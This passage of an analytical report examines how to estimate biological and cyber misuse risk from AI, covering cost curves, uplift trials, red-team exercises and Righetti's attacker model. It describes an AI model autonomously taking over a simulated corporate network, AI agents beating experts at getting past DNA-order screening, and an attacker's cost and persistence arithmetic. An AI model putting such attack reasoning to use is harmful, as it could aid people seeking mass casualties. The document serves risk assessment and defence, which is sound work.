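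If a forecaster in 2020 had started from Twist's 7 cents and assumed that the old 26% decline would resume, they would have predicted 1.2 cents for 2026, about a sixth of the actual price. Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula, with the noise taken from their fitted line, gives a 95% range of about 0.2 to 8 cents. The actual price is just inside that range, which is consistent with the error model, but the range is too wide to have been much use in making decisions.

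A product can also improve while its price stays flat. Twist's basic genes had about one error per 3,000 base pairs in 2020 and arrived in six to nine working days. They now have one error per 7,500 base pairs and arrive in two to four days. Some products did get cheaper. In 2025 Elegen cut the price of its long, complex DNA by a quarter, to as little as 15 cents a base pair.

Carlson attributes the slowdown mostly to business reasons. The industry relied on chemistry that was decades old, and labour and rent had come to cost more than the materials. Demand for DNA was also limited, because a manufacturer needs only one correct copy of a sequence, which living cells then reproduce for nothing. Better phones need more transistors, so chipmakers could sell ever more transistors as prices fell, while DNA suppliers that cut prices risked shrinking their own market. Moore's law held partly because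 Intel planned for it, and no firm had the same reason to keep a Carlson curve going.

Short strands made in tiny quantities on chips called arrays are far cheaper than the ones in the table. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), another of Carlson's posts, reports claimed prices of $0.00001 to $0.001 a base and says that suppliers can now readily assemble genes from such strands. But a finished gene costs at least 7 cents a base pair, 70 times the top of that range, so even within one small industry the price of the raw material is a poor guide to the price of the product.

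### AI prices

The first problem with AI cost curves is deciding what to hold fixed. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, fell about five- to tenfold a year. Over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models were bigger and did more reasoning.

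If an attack needs a fixed level of AI ability, the attacker's AI costs should fall quickly. But if defenders keep improving, the attacker may need the newest model each year, and those costs could rise. This is one reason to be suspicious of forecasts based only on the falling cost of a fixed level of ability.

Developers sell AI by the token, a fragment of text, but a lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper. Suppose the price per token falls tenfold but a newer system uses 20 times as many tokens. Each attempt now costs twice as much, say $2 instead of $1. If the success rate has risen from 10% to 80%, though, the average cost of a completed task has dropped from $10 to $2.50. The price has fallen tenfold per token, doubled per attempt and fallen fourfold per completed task.

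Real costs per task vary enormously. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), the same set of data-analysis tasks cost an average of $8.46 each with GPT-6 Astra and at most 5.5 cents with GLM, a ratio of about 150. Those costs are per attempt, including attempts that gave wrong answers. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use differed greatly between coding problems, and even between runs, and that runs using more tokens were not more likely to succeed. An attacker's budget would therefore be hard to predict.

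Historical series for the price per task are less reliable than they look. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) multiplies each model's listed price by the number of output tokens it needs to finish a fixed set of tests. The token counts date from July or August 2026, but the paper also applies them to earlier months, so 66% of its per-task observations use a count made after the month they describe. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it would miss any change over time in how many tokens a model needed.

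Part of the fall in price comes from algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same result from less computing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it improves about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and using only open models to reduce the effect of competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a figure of 3.22 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. At 3.22, a tenfold saving takes about two years, but the interval allows anything from about 14 months to more than five years.

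The same paper cites an estimate that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the system. If that is right, someone building a small model on their own would have gained very little from a decade of progress. But an attacker who can rent or download a large model doesn't need to build one.

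The lag between closed and open models matters because the company running a closed model can refuse requests and close accounts, while anyone with enough hardware can run an open model, whose developer has published its trained parameters. To measure the lag, an analyst counts the months between a closed model first reaching some level of ability and an open model matching it.

Suppose that a closed model first performs some task at a cost of $1,000, and an open model matches it nine months later at the same cost. If the closed model's developer would turn attackers away, an attacker with $10,000 has to wait nine months for the open model. An attacker with only $10 must also wait for the price to fall a hundredfold, which takes another two to three years if prices fall five- to tenfold a year. The lag between closed and open models therefore matters most for well-funded attackers, while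 price matters most for the rest. Any estimate of the lag depends on the test used, since an open model could match a closed one on exam questions and still be well behind on long practical tasks. The estimate will hold in future only if developers keep publishing their best models.

### From a cheap input to an affordable attack

Suppose the $1 million capability is an attack, with half its cost going to a purchased input whose price is falling and half to skilled labour at constant wages. After 9.2 years the input costs $50,000 instead of $500,000, but the attack still costs $550,000. An analyst who applied the input's cost curve to the whole attack would have forecast $100,000. However cheap the input becomes, the attack will cost at least $500,000.

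In general, if an input makes up a share s of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, the total falls to

1 − s + s/k

of what it was. Carlson's own example, from *On DNA and Transistors*, is a commercial product that costs $50 million or more to develop. Cutting its DNA bill from $50,000 to $500 saves about 0.1%. He also points out that most of the cost of engineering an organism lies in integrating the new DNA and testing the result. Attackers may settle for much less testing than a company would, so their shares will differ, but they too have to make the thing work.

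Failed attempts raise the cost of an attack. If the $550,000 attack works one time in five, a success costs $2.75 million on average, assuming the attacker can keep trying. Many could not, because they would run out of money or be imprisoned. Legal barriers can stop an attack without changing any listed price, for instance when a supplier refuses to sell. Tacit knowledge is just as hard to price, because someone who lacks the practical skill may have to hire a person who has it, spend years learning it, or give up.

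The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because a cheap input may replace an expensive one. If AI took over 80% of the labour in the example for $5,000, the attack would cost $155,000 instead of $550,000. Cheaper DNA has no comparable effect, because it doesn't give anyone the skills to use it. Testing whether AI can replace skilled labour in this way requires experiments with real users, because price curves don't measure it.

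Defenders' costs may be falling too. Cheaper AI helps people find software flaws in order to fix them, and cheaper DNA sequencing should help laboratories that monitor for new diseases more than it helps attackers. If costs fall tenfold on both sides, the ratio between them stays the same, but anyone with $100,000 can now afford an attack that used to cost $1 million. Defenders also have to pay staff to install updates or investigate alarms, and the cost of that labour does not fall as fast as the price of AI tokens.

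## What do uplift trials and red-team exercises measure?

Researchers use uplift trials and red-team exercises to find out whether AI can replace an attacker's skilled labour. In an uplift trial, they give a tool to some participants but not others and compare how many in each group can do a task, which helps estimate how many people are capable of an attack. In a red-team exercise, a team or an AI system has permission to try to plan an attack or break through a defence, which helps estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. Neither measures how many people want to attack or how much harm they could do.

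### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, the organisers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as novices with no laboratory training, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the AI tool and the internet, while the control group gets only the internet. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more motivated than those who don't. The control group has internet access because uplift is the gain over what an attacker could already do without the tool.

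The group with AI and the control group attempt the same task in the same time. Scorers do not know which group produced each result, because a scorer who expected AI to help might mark its users more generously. Participants do know whether they have the tool, so a control group that feels disadvantaged may try less hard.

The result is usually a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share of the tool group that succeeds ÷ share of the control group that succeeds

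If 12 of 60 people succeed with the tool and 6 of 60 without it, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. Researchers also report a 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. They call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a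 virus that is not known to cause disease.

Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in laboratory technique. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them. The researchers had registered their main measure of success, completing the three core tasks, in advance, and they counted people who dropped out as failures.

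Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people in the control group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so these data are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. So few people succeeded that two more successes among the AI users would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

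The AI users did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues included all participants. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI users and 55% of the control group succeeded. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a difference that was significant on a one-sided test (one that tests only for a benefit from AI). This result would have been borderline on a two-sided test and was one of several comparisons, so it is suggestive at best.

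Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as for the main result only by coincidence.) They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But it uses much more of the data, and it gives a probability of about 86% that AI helped at least a little.

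The AI users also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI users than of the other participants reached each of 21 steps. These 21 results are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be. But they are consistent with a modest benefit that eight weeks was too short to turn into finished work.

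A very large uplift looks unlikely for these models and these users. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, assumed an elevenfold uplift in his scenario, which is far outside both intervals. The trial is evidence that novices were not getting an uplift that large by mid-2025, but it does not rule out his scenario, which concerned better AI and people with science or engineering degrees.

The control group's 6.6% is useful in its own right because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Real attackers might do worse than the control group because they would have to set up a laboratory and buy materials, both of which Active Site supplied. They might do better because they could keep trying for longer than eight weeks. The participants practised separate tasks, some of them simplified, so none carried out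 a project from start to finish.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Specialists and forecasters also expected more successes than occurred. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a near-doubling of the success rate.

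A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the success rate without the tool and q is the rate with it. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | About 320 |
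| 6.6% | 21.6% | About 80 |
| 30% | 60% | About 40 |
| 55% | 69% | About 200 |

A trial would need about 640 people in total to detect a doubling of a 6.6% success rate, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. With the one-sided test they used, it would need about 500. Detecting a doubling from 30% would take only about 80 people. Trials are therefore least informative about tasks that very few people can do, which are often the ones that matter most for catastrophic attacks.

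METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million, but the actual cost would probably be lower because METR reports that most of the costs are fixed. Staff are harder to find than money, because the trial took four people more than a year.

Organisers could instead choose an easier task, so that more people succeed and a smaller trial is enough. But the result would be weaker evidence about attacks, which require the hard parts too. Recording participants' progress step by step is probably a better compromise, as long as nobody treats partial progress as completing the task.

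### Bigger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. The researchers gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems that people can solve entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. The researchers had scores from human experts for four sets, and AI-assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes a question.

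In the study by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, and later work has repeated the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It divides the AI users' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the other group's odds. Odds ratios exaggerate the increase in the success rate more when success is common. For example, a rise from 30% to 60% doubles the success rate but gives an odds ratio of 3.5.

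The study also had only 57 participants, fewer than Hong's. Ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work, which made up six of the eight sets, and alternated between using AI and not using it. The effect is large enough that it is probably not all chance, but thousands of answers from ten people are weaker evidence than the same number of answers from thousands of people would be.

The two results can both be right because they concern different kinds of success. A novice answering a multiple-choice question can copy the model's answer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology test by the non-profit SecureBio, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. Those novices would have done better by submitting a good model's answers unchanged. In a laboratory, a novice who has the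 right answer still has to do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive.

An improvement in planning can also be hard to see in the final result. Suppose 70% of novices can plan a procedure correctly without AI and 90% can with it, but only 10% of those with a correct plan can carry it out. AI removes two-thirds of the planning failures, but the overall success rate rises only from 7% to 9%. A trial would need nearly 3,000 people per group to detect that difference reliably.

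How much AI helps with planning depends on what people can find without it. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper for the one set of problems where they found no benefit. They suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage in finding and explaining information, although mistakes in the instructions make that set hard to interpret. Hong's participants also had plenty of help besides AI, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

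### Was the advice wrong?

The AI users in Hong's trial often got bad advice, so these two studies don't establish that AI supplies the knowledge and that tacit skill is the remaining barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for DNA assembly, a task that only 12 of the 77 AI users completed. In the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the right materials, which suggested that most of them then failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that many had also asked for and used wrong materials. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench might therefore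 have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. People who chose the right materials may have been more careful workers, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it cannot show how much, because uplift also depends on which materials the control group chooses.

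Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection, because the simplest kind of misuse requires only basic skills. They draw on their own experience, not an experiment. Hong's control group partly supports this, since more than half of it learned without a teacher to grow cells, a task that people had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But only one in fifteen of the group completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience still seems to have been a substantial obstacle to the harder work.

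### Planning exercises and trials with experts

Earlier studies mostly tested planning. In 2024 RAND published a study in which 36 people, in teams of three, planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference in viability between those made with a language model and those made without one.

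The exercise was too small to show much more than that. With only twelve teams divided among three conditions, only an enormous effect from AI would have been significant. All the plans were poor, so it was also hard to tell whether AI improved them slightly. Some participants lost time because the models refused to help. By contrast, almost 90% of the AI users in Zhang's study gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

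OpenAI ran a trial of its GPT-4 model around the same time with 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. Accuracy improved slightly in both groups, more among the experts, but the gains were not statistically significant. Anthropic's more recent trials found larger effects. In late 2025 it reported that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task with its Claude Opus 4.5 model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial, scores averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, although even the best plans had serious flaws.

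The average score can rise without raising the chance of success. If a plan needs ten things right to work, the average could rise from four to seven and there may still be no plan that works. The rise does suggest that experts would need less extra help, or fewer attempts, to produce a working plan. The results would be more useful for estimating risk if developers also reported how many plans had no fatal error.

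Trials with novices help assess diffusion risk (the risk that more people could cause harm), while trials with experts help assess amplification risk (the risk that the worst possible harm could grow). METR considers trials with teams of experts essential but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Developers also test their own products, usually with small groups, and independent trials would help with both problems.

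### Success and failure in red-team exercises

A red-team exercise usually has no control group. The organisers set up a target, let the attackers attack it, and count how often they succeed. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether AI models could take over a simulated corporate network without human help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10.

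A single success shows that an AI system can carry out such a long attack alone, at least on networks like this one, even if every other run failed. Before those runs, someone could reasonably have argued that no AI system could do this. Estimating how often the attack works takes many more runs.

The exact 95% interval for the success probability is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would appear more than a third of the time. These runs are therefore poor evidence that the later version is better, though it may well be. The formula for uplift trials also applies here, and it gives about 40 runs of each version to reliably detect a rise from 30% to 60%.

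The cost of an attack is uncertain too, because it depends on the success rate. If each run uses $100 of computing and 30% of runs succeed, a successful attack costs about $330 on average, but across the interval for the success rate, the cost ranges from about $150 to $1,500. An AI system can at least log every attempt and its cost automatically, which solves the counting problem that Slayton met in the US cyber defence exercise.

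Extra runs on the same network would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network. A model might succeed every time because the network happens to contain a weakness the model is good at exploiting. To estimate success against companies in general, AISI would need to test the model on many networks that resemble real ones, including their mistakes.

Failure is weaker evidence than success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. After 10 failures, p could still be about 26% (the approximation gives 30%), and after 100 failures it could still be about 3%. An attacker with a 3% chance per attempt would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

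That calculation assumes the red team tried as hard as a real attacker would. It might have had too little time, used the model badly, or missed a method somebody else would think of. Repeating the same method does not fix this. A developer that wants reassurance from the red team's failures should also give the team more time, better tools and people with different ideas, and check whether any of these changes the result.

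### Live defenders

The AISI network had no live defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. On a defended network, an attacker has to finish before somebody notices and responds. If each step of a ten-step attack carries a 10% chance of detection, about 35% of attacks would go undetected. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended network would succeed about 21% of the time, assuming that detection always stops the attack.

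In a real company, defenders may also learn from a failed attempt, fix the weakness and watch for the attacker's return. In a simulation, the organisers reset the network after each run, so the tenth attempt is as easy as the first. When defenders learn, fifty attempts at one company give an attacker a much lower chance of success than one attempt at each of fifty companies. The usual formulas for repeated attempts therefore overestimate the chance of success against a single company, but are about right for attempts spread across fifty.

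But some companies hardly watch their networks, as Slayton's account of poor management implies, and for them a simulation without defenders may be fairly realistic. A determined attacker could also add human help or spend weeks studying the target. A good exercise would therefore test several levels of defence and report the attacker's success rate at each, which would also show how much each level helps. If a monitoring team cuts the success rate from 60% to 20%, a company can compare that reduction with the team's salaries.

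### Testing a defence

Red-team exercises can also test a single safeguard. Many companies that make DNA screen their orders by checking each sequence for resemblance to known dangerous ones. In a test reported in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues used AI to design altered versions of harmful proteins, working entirely on computers, and checked whether screening software would detect them. Some programs missed many of the altered versions. After the developers repaired the software, it caught nearly all of the versions that the researchers thought most likely to work.

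The test found a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it and led to a repair, which is about as much as a red-team exercise can do. The detection rates call for more caution, because a program repaired in response to one set of sequences may do less well on a new set. The best check is a set that the developers have not seen. AI may also keep producing harder tests, since *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on a task that involved getting past screening.

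A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms. Software that flagged every order would catch every dangerous one, but no company would use it. If one order in a million were malicious and screening software wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, staff would have to investigate about 10,000 harmless orders for each malicious one. That labour is part of the cost of defence. The detection rate applies only to companies that screen. If a tenth of the market did not screen orders, an attacker who knew which companies to use could avoid even a perfect program.

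### How results age

Active Site's trial began to go out of date before it finished. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial, and Active Site gave its participants two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through. Computer tests go out of date too. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer reveal much about new models, and that recent progress was concentrated in the difficult tasks.

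METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the cheaper computer tests, which developers can repeat for every release. This would work for a model that its developer can withdraw or restrict if a trial reveals a problem. An open model would have to go through a trial before release, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

An old result can still help with a forecast, because today's best system is a reasonable proxy for the one most people will have later, when an open model catches up or prices fall. Hong's participants used models without some of the safety filters that ordinary customers faced, so the trial may be a better guide to what an open model of similar ability would offer than to what the public could do in 2025. If open models were nine months behind, a trial of the best closed model could give governments nine months' warning,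 minus the time it took to run and publish the trial. An eight-week trial and six months of analysis would leave only about a month.

The proxy is imperfect because the users change along with the models. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture to the model, although a picture might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. If people learn to use AI better, or somebody builds tools that guide them, the same models could eventually help novices more than the trial showed.

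The tools available to the control group change as well. In 2025 Active Site had to block AI summaries in search engines to give its control group an internet without AI. Soon the best alternative already available to an attacker will be last year's open model, and developers have begun to use open models as the baseline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who planned using Beam, the company's new open model, to novices who used another open model. The small trial found no statistically significant difference, and the company's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

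Comparing a new model with last year's is a sensible way to decide whether one more release adds to the risk, but small increases can accumulate unnoticed. If each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by a factor of 1.3 over the previous one, an affordable trial is unlikely to detect any single increase, yet the fifth model multiplies the original rate by 3.7. Adding a third group with no AI would let organisers measure the whole increase, as long as they can still find people willing to work without it.

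## How many people could attack, and how many would?

An uplift trial can show what share of novices could complete part of an attack, but not how many people in the world could attack or how many would try. Analysts can roughly count the people with the means, because universities publish the number of degrees they award, surveys record how much money people have, and suppliers list equipment prices. Analysts have far less evidence about intent, because very few people have tried to cause a catastrophe and the police do not publicise every plot they stop.

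The fullest public attempt to estimate both numbers is Righetti's model of epidemics started by lone attackers. It multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the education and money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside it, such as suppliers' checks and the police. R is the share who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. E is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people, and D is the average number of deaths if it does. A, L and O describe capability, and only R describes intent.

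### Counting people with the means

Righetti divides potential attackers into people with PhDs in laboratory biology, science and engineering graduates without such a PhD, and everyone else. For the first group, he starts with US records, which show about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. People who graduated over a 45-year span could still be working, but fewer people earned these PhDs in the past and some of their skills are out of date, so he counts 16 years' worth at the current rate, or about 42,000 people. Experts estimate that the equipment costs between $10,000 and $100,000, and he estimates that 60% of the group could afford it. He then multiplies by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gives about 87,000 people. After checking this figure against private sources, he raised it to 150,000, with a 90% interval from 40,000 to 400,000.

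The same method gives about 20 million science and engineering graduates and 200 million others. A tool that helped only 1% of the graduates would add more capable people than there are biology PhDs in the model. Degrees are a crude measure of ability, since some people learn laboratory work without a degree and many graduates have never done any. Righetti acknowledges that an analyst could group people by wealth or initiative instead, but the data on education is much better.

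### How long would an attacker keep trying?

Laboratory work involves repeated failure, so L depends on how soon people give up. Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers carry on for each doubling of the time required. Of those who try for a month, the share still trying after m months is then

share remaining = 1/m

This leaves a third of them after three months, a sixth after six months and a twelfth after a year.

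Part of the evidence comes from the researcher Rose Hadshar, who used public records to estimate how long past plots had lasted. She looked at 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and 14 by lone attackers, mostly with explosives. At least 46% of the CBRN plots lasted three months, and at least 23% lasted a year. For the lone attackers, the figures were at least 67% and 7%. Many plots ended in arrest, and those plotters might otherwise have continued. But the records omit people who lost interest after a few weeks without being noticed, so the true share that persists could be higher or lower. Righetti also checked the curve against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses, which are weak evidence about terrorists. His 90% interval for the share still trying after a year runs from 2% to 30%.

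The curve strongly affects L. In a survey that Righetti used, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of making the virus after three months' work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. The table combines those answers with the curve and excludes any success in the first three months.

| How long people keep trying | Share of people | Chance of success | Successes as a share of everyone who tries |
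|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 months | 67% | About 0 | About 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 17% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.29% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.58% |

The total is about 1%, the value Righetti uses for science graduates. More than half of the successes come from the one in twelve people who keep trying for a year.

If AI halved the time needed at every stage, the total would double to 2%, because twice as many people would last long enough to reach each stage. But even if everyone could do in a month what now takes a year, only 7% would succeed. To reach the 11% that Righetti's AI scenario assumes, AI would have to make a short effort more productive than a year's work is now.

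He takes the 11% from an imagined three-month trial and applies it to all science graduates who would try. On his own curve, only a third of them would last three months. If those who stopped between three and six months succeeded 11% of the time, those who continued past six months would have to succeed about 55% of the time for the overall rate to reach 11%. That is possible with very good AI, but it requires a stronger assumption than the trial result alone.

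Estimates for people with PhDs also vary widely. Twelve experts in an earlier study gave highly skilled individuals a 55% to 75% chance of success, while the survey's figures, adjusted for people giving up, implied about 11%. Righetti settled on 20%, with an interval from 5% to 50%. Almost no direct data existed at the time, and Active Site's later trial tested only novices.

### Putting the six factors together

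To estimate O, Righetti looked at other difficult crimes. In a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain CBRN weapons, 45% succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals seeking biological agents did. He used plots against US presidents as a minimum (2 of 32 injured the target) and sophisticated heists as a maximum (18 of 23 succeeded). He then raised his estimate for people without PhDs. Anyone who could manage the laboratory work would probably be more capable than the average criminal, so multiplying L by an average criminal's success rate would count the same incompetence twice.

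He chose 20% for E, based largely on private conversations with experts, who disagreed about whether known viruses could cause such an epidemic. He withheld some of the reasoning because it is sensitive. He set D at 2.5 million deaths, based mostly on natural epidemics.

The next table multiplies his point values. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for today and the second applies if AI has passed his thresholds.

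| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Would overcome other obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Able to attack | 20,000, 40,000 | 66,000, 726,000 | 66,000, 660,000 |
| Would try each year, per million people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
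| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12%, 0.24% | 0.04%, 0.87% | 0.01%, 0.26% |

In the model, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.17% today and 1.4% with AI. Biology PhDs account for about 70% of today's risk, though they make up less than 0.1% of the people modeled. With AI, science graduates account for about 60% of the risk.

One of the AI thresholds requires judges to give attack plans that science graduates made with AI an average score of 7 out of 9, compared with 3.5 for teams with only the internet in an earlier study. Yet O is the same in both scenarios, because Righetti assumes that AI would make planning easier but that the newly capable people would be less competent on average, and that the two effects roughly cancel out.

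His main tables label O as the share "caught or stopped", but in his text and detailed calculations he uses it as the share who get through. The second reading makes more sense, because people with PhDs should find it easier to explain their purchases. Taking the label literally would leave today's risk at 0.17% but raise the AI figure to 2.4%. The value of O for people without PhDs is also inconsistent: it is 33% in one table, 26% in others and 50% in the text. The AI scenario gives a risk of 1.1% a year at 26% and 2.0% at 50%.

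Righetti's headline figures, 0.15% today and 1.0% with AI, are medians from a simulation that repeatedly drew each factor from a range. The simulation's median number of capable people is 89,000 today and 981,000 with AI, while multiplying the point values gives about 152,000 and 1.4 million. He reports 2,000 deaths a year today and 14,000 with AI, and values the difference at about $100 billion. He calls these expected deaths, but they are also medians. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million would give 3,750 deaths a year today rather than 2,000.

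A second AI scenario, in which AI also helps discover more dangerous viruses, raises the risk to 1.3% a year and deaths to 52,000. Most of the extra deaths come from assuming that D rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, and hardly any come from additional attackers.

Anyone citing the results should say which version they used. Righetti's web summary gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and harm of about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion a year. The percentages match the median estimates of the 11 specialists and forecasters who reviewed the model, not Righetti's own. The reviewers had read a draft containing his numbers, so their broad agreement with him is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be. Some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

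### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many people with few resources pose a greater biological risk than the few actors with a lot. They treat an attack as a chain of N steps, all of which must succeed. If s(x) is the chance that an actor of power x completes one step, then

chance of completing the attack = s(x)^N

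As an actor's power x increases, its chance of success, s(x), rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1, while the number of actors with that much power falls steeply. Attacks that require more steps favour powerful actors, because a low chance of success shrinks much faster than a high one when multiplied by itself.

Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing each step of an attack, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. If everyone tries a five-step attack once, we should expect about six successes by the strong actors and 0.1 by the weak ones. With three steps, we should expect about seven by the strong and ten by the weak, and with two steps, about eight by the strong and 100 by the weak.

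*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that if an attack occurred, a highly capable actor would probably be behind it, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps an attack requires falls. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit, so a tool that helps only with easy steps adds little risk.

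Righetti's results follow the same pattern. In his model, most of the risk today comes from the small group of people with biology PhDs, but once AI makes the hardest step easier, most of it comes from people without one. He leaves out governments and well-funded groups, so his model cannot show whether lone attackers matter more than those groups. Sandberg and Nelson include powerful actors, but risk depends on willingness to attack as well as ability. If the ten strong actors in the example were governments with no wish to start an epidemic, nearly all of the risk would come from the weak actors, however many steps the attack had.

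### How many would try?

Records of past attacks are an obvious source of evidence about intent. In *Pick Your POICN*, Binder and Ackerman (2019) criticized research on CBRN terrorism for relying on a handful of prominent cases, and introduced a database of 517 events between 1990 and 2017. The version described by Binder (2025) has 593 events up to 2024, with separate databases on the attackers' backgrounds and on criminal cases without an ideological motive. The larger total does not show how fast attacks are increasing, because the project also merged databases, according to the *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) from START, a terrorism research centre in Maryland.

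Very few of these events resemble an attempt to start an epidemic. From such records, Righetti estimated that about two science graduates in thirty years might have tried to start one if they had thought it feasible. Because that number is so small, he also used data on other kinds of violence, polls about extreme beliefs, and a survey of specialists and forecasters.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
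|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN plots, science graduates only | 0.01 | A rough estimate |
| Plots to kill US presidents | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix | A rough estimate |
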